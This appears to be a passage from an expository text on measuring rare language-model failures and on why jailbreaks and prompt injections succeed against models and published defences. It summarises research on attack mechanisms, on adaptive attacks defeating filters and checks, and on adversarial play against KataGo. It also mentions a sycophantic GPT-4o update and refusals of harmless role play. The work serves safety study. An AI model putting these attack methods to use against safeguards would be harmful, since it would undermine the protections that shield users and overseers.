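The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among these queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. The product in the formula is the chance that no answer fails. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

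To forecast either quantity, they need to estimate how dangerous the worst of, say, 90,000 queries will be after seeing only 900. Engineers face a similar problem when they design a wall to withstand a once-in-1,000-years flood but have only 50 years of river levels. The average level is little help, but the highest floods often follow a regular pattern. Each tenfold increase in the number of years raises the expected highest level by about the same amount, so engineers can extend the pattern beyond the years they have measured. This method comes from *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns.

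Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern, after conversion into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For high scores, the pattern implies a straight line,

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so it equals $-(\log n + b)/a$. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast.

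Suppose, for illustration, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries, about 3.4 at 100,000 and about 2.5 at a million. The worst of a million queries would then fail about once in 340 tries, even though the developer's 1,000 test queries would probably have produced no failures.

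To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then used token probabilities, rather than thousands of sampled answers, to calculate how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of their two base models was to respond with one particular harmful sentence. From 100 to 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

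Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

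Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals harmful content. This check can catch harmful answers with different wording. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

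The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adjust their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested models from 2024, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line a thousand times further than they could check. The line may stay straight that far, but a small error in its slope, which is fitted to ten points, would grow with the distance.

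Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test was easier. They took 7,725 reworded requests, 25 versions of each of 309 originals, and randomly divided them into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every "unseen" request must therefore have had other versions of the same original in the test set.

### When an estimate is zero

Forecasts of this kind depend on good estimates of very low probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how to make and judge such estimates. They describe their work as complementary to that of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts they do not correct.

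Some methods search for inputs that trigger a rare event and return an estimate of zero when they find none. Like a clean test record, this shows only that the search found nothing. Common formulas for scoring estimates are also undefined at zero, because they take the estimate's logarithm or divide by it. To address this, Parulekar and Liu propose a formula that gives zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

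Their own estimation method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose runners face nine hurdles, and one in ten of those who reach each hurdle clears it. Then one runner in a billion clears all nine, and we can calculate that without watching a billion runners. Similarly, the method moves through the model's internal states in stages, each closer to the event, and multiplies together the estimated chances of reaching each stage from the one before.

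When underestimates and overestimates count about equally, this method usually beats the best earlier one, which tends to overestimate. When underestimates count much more than overestimates, the earlier method does better. A developer worried about a catastrophe might therefore reasonably prefer the earlier method, even though it is less accurate.

The evidence comes from models with only one to four layers, and the rare event is one particular token becoming the most likely to follow a random string of tokens. The results may not apply to harmful answers from a commercial chatbot. The experiment also shows that estimates this small are hard to check. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text, but an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times among them, so its measured rate would have a standard error of 48%.

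### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could show that a program meets it. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and we started with no view about its failure rate. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

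$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, a 9% chance of another 10,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. To have a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, we would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 114 years.

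Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Multiplying the failure rates of two systems that check each other can also understate how often both fail. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. But when researchers had different teams write programs for the same task, the gain was much smaller, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Using a second language model to check the first probably has the same limitation, since different companies' models tend to get the same questions wrong.

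Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence in such low rates has to come largely from evidence other than test results. They later helped to write a partial reply to their own argument. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the confidence that careful design and inspection can provide. Let $q$ be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all, and let $f$ be its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one. The chance of $n$ flights without failure is then

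$$q + (1-q)(1-f)^n.$$

This never falls below $q$, however large $n$ becomes. If inspection justifies 99% confidence that there are no dangerous faults, the chance of a clean record over the whole life of the fleet is at least 99%. Regulators can rely on experience to guard against the remaining 1%. Test flights justify flying a few aircraft for six months, and if those months go well, they justify flying more aircraft for the next six.

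The first half of this reply does not work for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has grounds for believing that such a model has no faults. Setting $q$ to zero leaves $(1-f)^n$, which falls toward zero as the number of uses $n$ grows. Such a belief is more reasonable for a small piece of ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that blocks any output in an invalid format.

Gradual release suits language models better. A developer can offer a model to a small share of users, count the failures and expand if there are few. This works only if somebody notices the failures. OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update looked like a success, even though the update was sycophantic. The developer also has to keep the model unchanged during the rollout, because a low failure count for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

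Cheaper computing also weakens the 1993 argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They write that fast computers allow far longer tests than before, so doubts about whether the tests and the marking are trustworthy now matter more. This applies even more to language models. A large developer can probably afford to put three million questions to a model, but someone must still decide which answers are wrong. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, asking more questions won't reveal it.

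Daniels and Tudor think that even modest statistical claims about software are too optimistic. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. The usual answer is that probability describes our uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, even if the program itself does nothing at random. That answer holds only if future inputs resemble past ones. Chatbot users can change their questions overnight, as they did when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry", and someone looking for failures will choose questions that are rare in ordinary use.

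## Why attackers find failures that ordinary users do not

A model's average failure rate predicts how often ordinary users will see it fail, but an attacker wants one particular output and keeps changing the input until it appears. The attacker's chances depend on whether any input produces that output and on how hard such an input is to find.

Suppose a request can vary in 20 ways, each with two options, such as formal or casual. That gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible wordings. The model fails 99% of the time on one of them and never on the rest. If people use all the wordings equally often, the average failure rate is about one in a million, and a test of 1,000 random wordings would almost certainly miss the bad one. An attacker trying the wordings in random order would need about half a million attempts on average. But if the attacker could tell from each reply whether the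 last change had brought the wording closer to the bad one, they could settle the 20 choices one at a time, in about 20 attempts. Real replies are a much less reliable guide, but even weak hints can greatly shorten the search.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) compared plain requests with a search of this kind, using 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 and Claude v1.3 with none. The researchers then tried 28 attacks on each request. Most of the attacks worked on fewer than half of the requests, but for every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The two measures can therefore differ widely for the same model. Both models are long out of date, so the results don't show how easily today's models break.

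Researchers have several explanations for why a model that usually refuses a request will comply with some version of it. More than one could be right, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons are still insufficiently understood.

### Helpfulness and refusal pull against each other

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues call the conflict between these aims *competing objectives*. For example, a user might add to a harmful request some harmless-looking style rules that exclude the usual ways of refusing. The model then has to either break those rules or go against its safety training.

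To test this explanation, the researchers kept the harmful requests the same and changed the instructions that accompanied them. One attack, which told GPT-4 how to open its answer, worked on 22% of requests. When the attack specified a neutral opening instead, it worked on 6%. Another attack discouraged the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25%, but it never worked when the researchers reversed its rules. There were only 32 requests, so the first difference amounts to five requests and could be partly chance. The second amounts to eight and is harder to attribute to chance.

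Developers can train a model to refuse more often, but it may then refuse harmless requests too. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request presented as the same kind of role play.

*The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, argues that the conflict is inherent in language models. It points out that some jailbreaks escalate gradually from innocent requests, a technique that also works on people. A model that gives in is therefore doing what its training on human text taught it to do. This explains well why the problem is hard to remove. But people differ greatly in how easily they give in to such pressure, and models can too, so the conflict does not imply any particular failure rate.

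### Safety training covers less than the model can do

Pretraining text includes many languages, formats and codes, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this *mismatched generalization*. This is distribution shift, as with the altered riddles, except that an attacker chooses the shift.

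One attack wrote requests in a standard computer encoding, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded requests, and the attack worked on 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and the attack worked on 34%. The more capable model was more vulnerable because it had an ability that its safety training did not cover.

However, GPT-4's greater ability did not make it more vulnerable to every attack, and several role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data alone will not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This leaves open whether a developer could keep up by extending safety training as fast as the model's abilities grow.

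Attackers can combine techniques, which makes it difficult for developers to train a model against every attack. Three techniques that worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests to Claude v1.3 when used alone worked on 66% when used together. Thirty known techniques form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and training on each technique separately may not cover these combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this idea by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, and reports that the results support mismatched generalization.

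Prompt injection also works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is supposed to read as one stream of tokens. Russinovich and colleagues note that current designs do not rigorously separate the two, so the model has to work out which parts are instructions. Training can teach it to do this in most cases, but an attacker can look for a case unlike any of the training examples.

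### A refusal can depend on its first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had changed little more than how some models began their answers. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the share fell to 2.1%. The base model had no safety training, but it had learned from its training text how a refusal usually continues.

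Safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by making models likely to open with a refusal. To check this, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each point in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Attacks that make an agreeable opening more likely exploit the same weakness.

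A simple explanation is that models get almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical reason why training a model to refuse mostly changes the opening of its answer. If a model gives the correct next token probability $p$, training on that token raises its score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a base model gives "cannot" a probability of 5% at the start of an answer, but gives a later word in the refusal 99%. The increase is then proportional to 0.95 for "cannot" and 0.01 for the later word.

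Their theorem assumes that the later probabilities come close to one. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The force on later words would then be weaker but far from zero, so the theorem explains at most part of the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a further reason, that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signals from many places.

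Qi and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness. They trained the Llama model on 256 harmful requests, using examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The table shows attack success rates on the 330 requests before and after this training.

| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
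| Automated search for text to add to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training helped against every attack, which supports the explanation. It helped most against attacks that resembled the training, but the automated search still succeeded on nearly one request in five.

More recent work suggests that the first few words are only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, and the model often continued from that passage instead of returning to the refusal. They conclude that a model must be able to recover at any point in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state can become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Such a model has the information it needs to stop but continues anyway, much as some models count a list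 correctly internally and then output the wrong number.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. But the detailed measurements by Qi and Lyu and their colleagues come from small open models, so they do not show how much a refusal by one of today's leading models depends on its opening words.

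### Useful patterns can be fragile

An older explanation comes from research on image recognition and does not involve safety training. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many of these alterations work because models rely on real patterns that people can't see.

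Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A *feature* $f(x)$ is any number that the model can compute from picture $x$. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

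Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, including fragile ones. A faint texture might reliably identify cats in normal photographs, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without visibly changing the dog.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, so that an existing model misclassified them. They labelled each picture with the wrong class the model had chosen. To a person, the training set now looked like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

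A little of this accuracy may have come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened. But in a second version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new model still got 43.7% right. This explanation also accounts for why an attack found on one model often works on another, since models trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features.

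Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe how a network's internal organisation can create such weaknesses. Networks represent more features than they have separate dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

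$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

An attacker can combine small amounts of interference from many features. Suppose the feature for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of ten unrelated features. A normal picture might contain one of these at full strength, which adds a harmless 0.1 to the reading for "dog". An attacker who activates all ten adds 1.0, as much as a real dog would. Ordinary pictures almost never contain that combination, so an ordinary test would miss the problem.

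In small artificial networks, the attacks found by automatic search closely matched the ones this geometry predicts. As the networks' arrangements of features became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but is not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the stronger claim that it may be a primary cause. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is more cautious because much of the evidence from realistic networks is correlational.

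Language models have overlapping representations. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses between more than 128,000 tokens using an internal state of 4,096 numbers. But most of these experiments used images, where an attack causes a mistake. A jailbreak usually gets the model to do something it can do well, often through readable text. Fragile features and superposition are therefore more plausible explanations for attacks that add meaningless strings of characters than for attacks based on persuasion or role play.

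### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, reducing an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves some prompt that brings it out. They treat the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

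The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. A prompt changes the shares in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose the odds in favor of the bad component start at one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to one in favor of the bad component. The model then continues almost exactly as the bad component would.

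For the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They make two main assumptions:

- Whatever the prompt, the average score of the bad component's next sentence is at most $\gamma$, which is a negative number.
- Text from the bad component continues to favour that component over the good one. On average, each new sentence adds more than $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds, where $\beta$ is greater than zero.

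Then for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the required length is about five sentences. Making the bad component another billion times rarer raises it to only nine, because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. So a prompt of a few sentences might still produce a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary use.

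Under the same or slightly stronger assumptions, common precautions mean the attacker needs a longer prompt, but a prompt that works still exists. If the developer's hidden instructions are longer, the attacker's prompt has to be proportionally longer. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the system generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, this adds $\ln(1000)/\beta$ to the formula for the prompt's length, or about 1.4 sentences when $\beta=5$.

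### How realistic the assumptions are

It is plausible that a model is a mixture of two components, since training text comes from many sources and some contain worse behaviour than others. The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt is much stronger. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of insulting its user, but always apologises in the next sentence. A prompt full of insults would then produce an apology. The theorem does not apply to this model, because it requires a persistently insulting component and a nonzero chance of an insult is not enough.

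Safety training can aim for this kind of recovery. Qi and colleagues, for example, trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. If a model learns to become more careful as a conversation becomes more hostile, hostile text will no longer reliably strengthen its bad behaviour. But when Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful passages into refusals, small models often continued them, as we would expect from the theorem. The assumption seems reasonable for those models, but nobody has shown whether it holds for the strongest current ones.

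Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B, a safety-trained open model. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to show a bad behaviour and used the copy's sentences as prompts. The original model began to behave badly too after about three sentences, close to the length the fitted theory implied. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment shows the mechanism can work in a real model, but the behaviours were mild, such as expressing disagreeable attitudes. A model that adopts a rude tone after reading rude text might still refuse to help with a crime.

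Their measurements also suggested that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ shortens the prompt an attacker needs, which would offset some of the benefit. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem has practical limits. It guarantees that a prompt exists, but an attacker without access to the bad component may not be able to find it. It concerns the score of the next sentence, while a harmful set of instructions may need many correct sentences. It also covers only the model, so a separate filter could block the prompt or the answer. The result supports the claim that some failure still exists and gives a reason to think that the prompt may be short, but it does not show that every product built on a language model is easy to break.

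### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can also retry a request many times with random changes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, just as the chance of seeing no errors does over many ordinary queries. But when researchers averaged over many harmful requests, the attack success rate approached 100% much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small number of very resistant requests can explain the difference.

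Suppose a third of requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%. The average success rate is 4% after one attempt, 25% after ten, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. The easy requests mostly succeed early, and after that the average rises only as the harder ones succeed.

If enough requests are very hard, the share that still fails after $k$ attempts falls roughly as a power law, $k^{-b}$, with $b$ constant. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern with 159 harmful requests to Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models from 2024. For Llama 3 8B, however, the share fell faster than a power law. Every request to it succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

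This makes it possible to forecast the results of many attempts from the results of a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates $b$ from 100 attempts per request. If the model has resisted all 100 attempts on 40% of requests and $b$ is 0.4, that share should fall to $0.4\times(100/1000)^{0.4}$, or 16%, after 1,000 attempts. In the paper's tests, these forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

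They also found that the attack with the highest success rate on the first attempt may not have the highest after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, random changes to the text were less successful than another attack at first but more successful by the 15th attempt. A developer who ranks threats by their success on a single attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed power law. In its model, $b$ rises slowly with the number of attempts, because extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law assumes. The last requests to succeed therefore take fewer attempts than a fixed $b$ would predict. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, the model predicted results for 10,000 attempts on open language models with three to nine billion weights. The two accounts may be hard to tell apart over a few hundred attempts,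 but they differ more as forecasts extend to more attempts.

These curves assume that attempts are independent and that nobody intervenes. An attacker who learns from the replies may succeed much sooner. A company that notices hundreds of similar requests can close the account before the success rate rises far, but it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded an open model.

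## Why defences against known attacks fail against new ones

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed set of old attacks against it and counting how many succeed. This measures protection against people who never change their methods. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works and uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next.

Suppose an email filter blocks every message that contains one of 500 phrases from last year's scams. It stops all of last year's scams, but a scammer whose message bounces can reword it until it gets through. Write $s(a,d)$ for the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $d$. Then the two kinds of attacker achieve

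$$\text{fixed set} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} s(a,d), \qquad \text{adaptive attacker} = \max_{a\in B(d)} s(a,d),$$

where $A$ is the set of old attacks, and $B(d)$ contains the attacks that someone can find against this particular defence with the time and money they have. A developer can build $d$ to stop everything in $A$, because $A$ came first. $B(d)$ depends on the defence, so the attacker always has the last move.

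A low success rate for old attacks may not come from the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, found that old ones worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent against them.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

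All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some inputs, score how close each comes to working, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help most.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
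- *Search* has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over many generations.
- *Human red-teaming* relies on people's ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

| Type of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
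| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because each test largely followed the set-up in the defence's original paper. Comparing them with results from fixed tests is more informative. On a standard set of old prompt injections, the attacks' success rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

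Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. Many successful injections instead presented the attacker's task as a step needed for the user's, so emphasising the user's task did not help. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against earlier jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defences and the kinds that worked without them.

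Training on known attacks failed for a similar reason. The models learned to resist the examples in their training sets, but attackers found styles those sets did not cover, often by imitating instructions from the system's operator. Research on images had already produced the same result. The only training that gave meaningful protection there involved searching for new attacks on the current model at every step, and it protected only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

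MELON, a defence against prompt injection, is easier to defeat when the attacker knows how it works. It runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the material it read probably contains an injection. An automated search for successful injections had a 76% success rate without a description of MELON. Given a description, the search found injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

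The study aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. On one subset of tasks, the automated search broke 69% and the human participants together broke all of them. A task counted as broken by humans if any participant in the competition broke it, so a lone attacker would probably do worse. Still, the results refute the claim that these defences stop nearly all attacks, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters only as a useful but limited layer of defence against unsophisticated attackers.

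Later work has found the same gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on old attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before releasing it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, checking an answer for a known secret is much easier than recognising any harmful answer.

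An adaptive attack may fail because the attack itself was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports a test of its own model with an automatic attacker that never got the feedback it needed to improve. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

### More attacks do not mean more variety

Training on a larger collection of known attacks does not always protect a model better against new ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automatic attack writers. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one found working injections for 69% of the training tasks and the other for 33%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model on each collection of injections, and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on.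 The most successful method worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

This seems to happen because an attack writer that finds a working strategy can keep earning rewards by rewording it, so thousands of examples may teach the defender about only a few strategies. But the test had just 40 tasks, and in the three other comparisons the results differed by only one or two tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a larger collection doesn't necessarily give better protection, but it is weak evidence that a larger collection makes protection worse.

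He and colleagues also built an attack writer that earns extra reward for strategies it has not used before. After three models were trained on its output, adaptive attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks, and the models performed ordinary tasks about as well as before. When the researchers used a cruder method, training Llama-8B to imitate recorded correct actions, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%.

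### Go programs as a controlled case

The board game Go allows a cleaner experiment, because every game has a clear winner and researchers can run thousands of them. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

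An opponent weak enough for amateurs to beat still defeated the Go program KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate dropped only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Even with its search increased to 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games to the original opponent.

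The researchers found the ring attack only after blocking an easier one. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. A simple rule against early passing made that opponent lose all 1,000 test games. The team then trained a new opponent against the protected program, and this opponent learned the ring attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues' original opponent won none of 50 games against the updated program. Wang's team then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo searched much more deeply than in the earlier 50.

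Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, a new opponent looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blindness to rings.

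| Defence | Effect on existing opponents | Win rates of newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | The original opponent no longer won | 91% with a new trick; 56% with a larger ring, against very deep search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | KataGo beat all the earlier opponents in most games | 81% against moderate search; 42% against very deep search |
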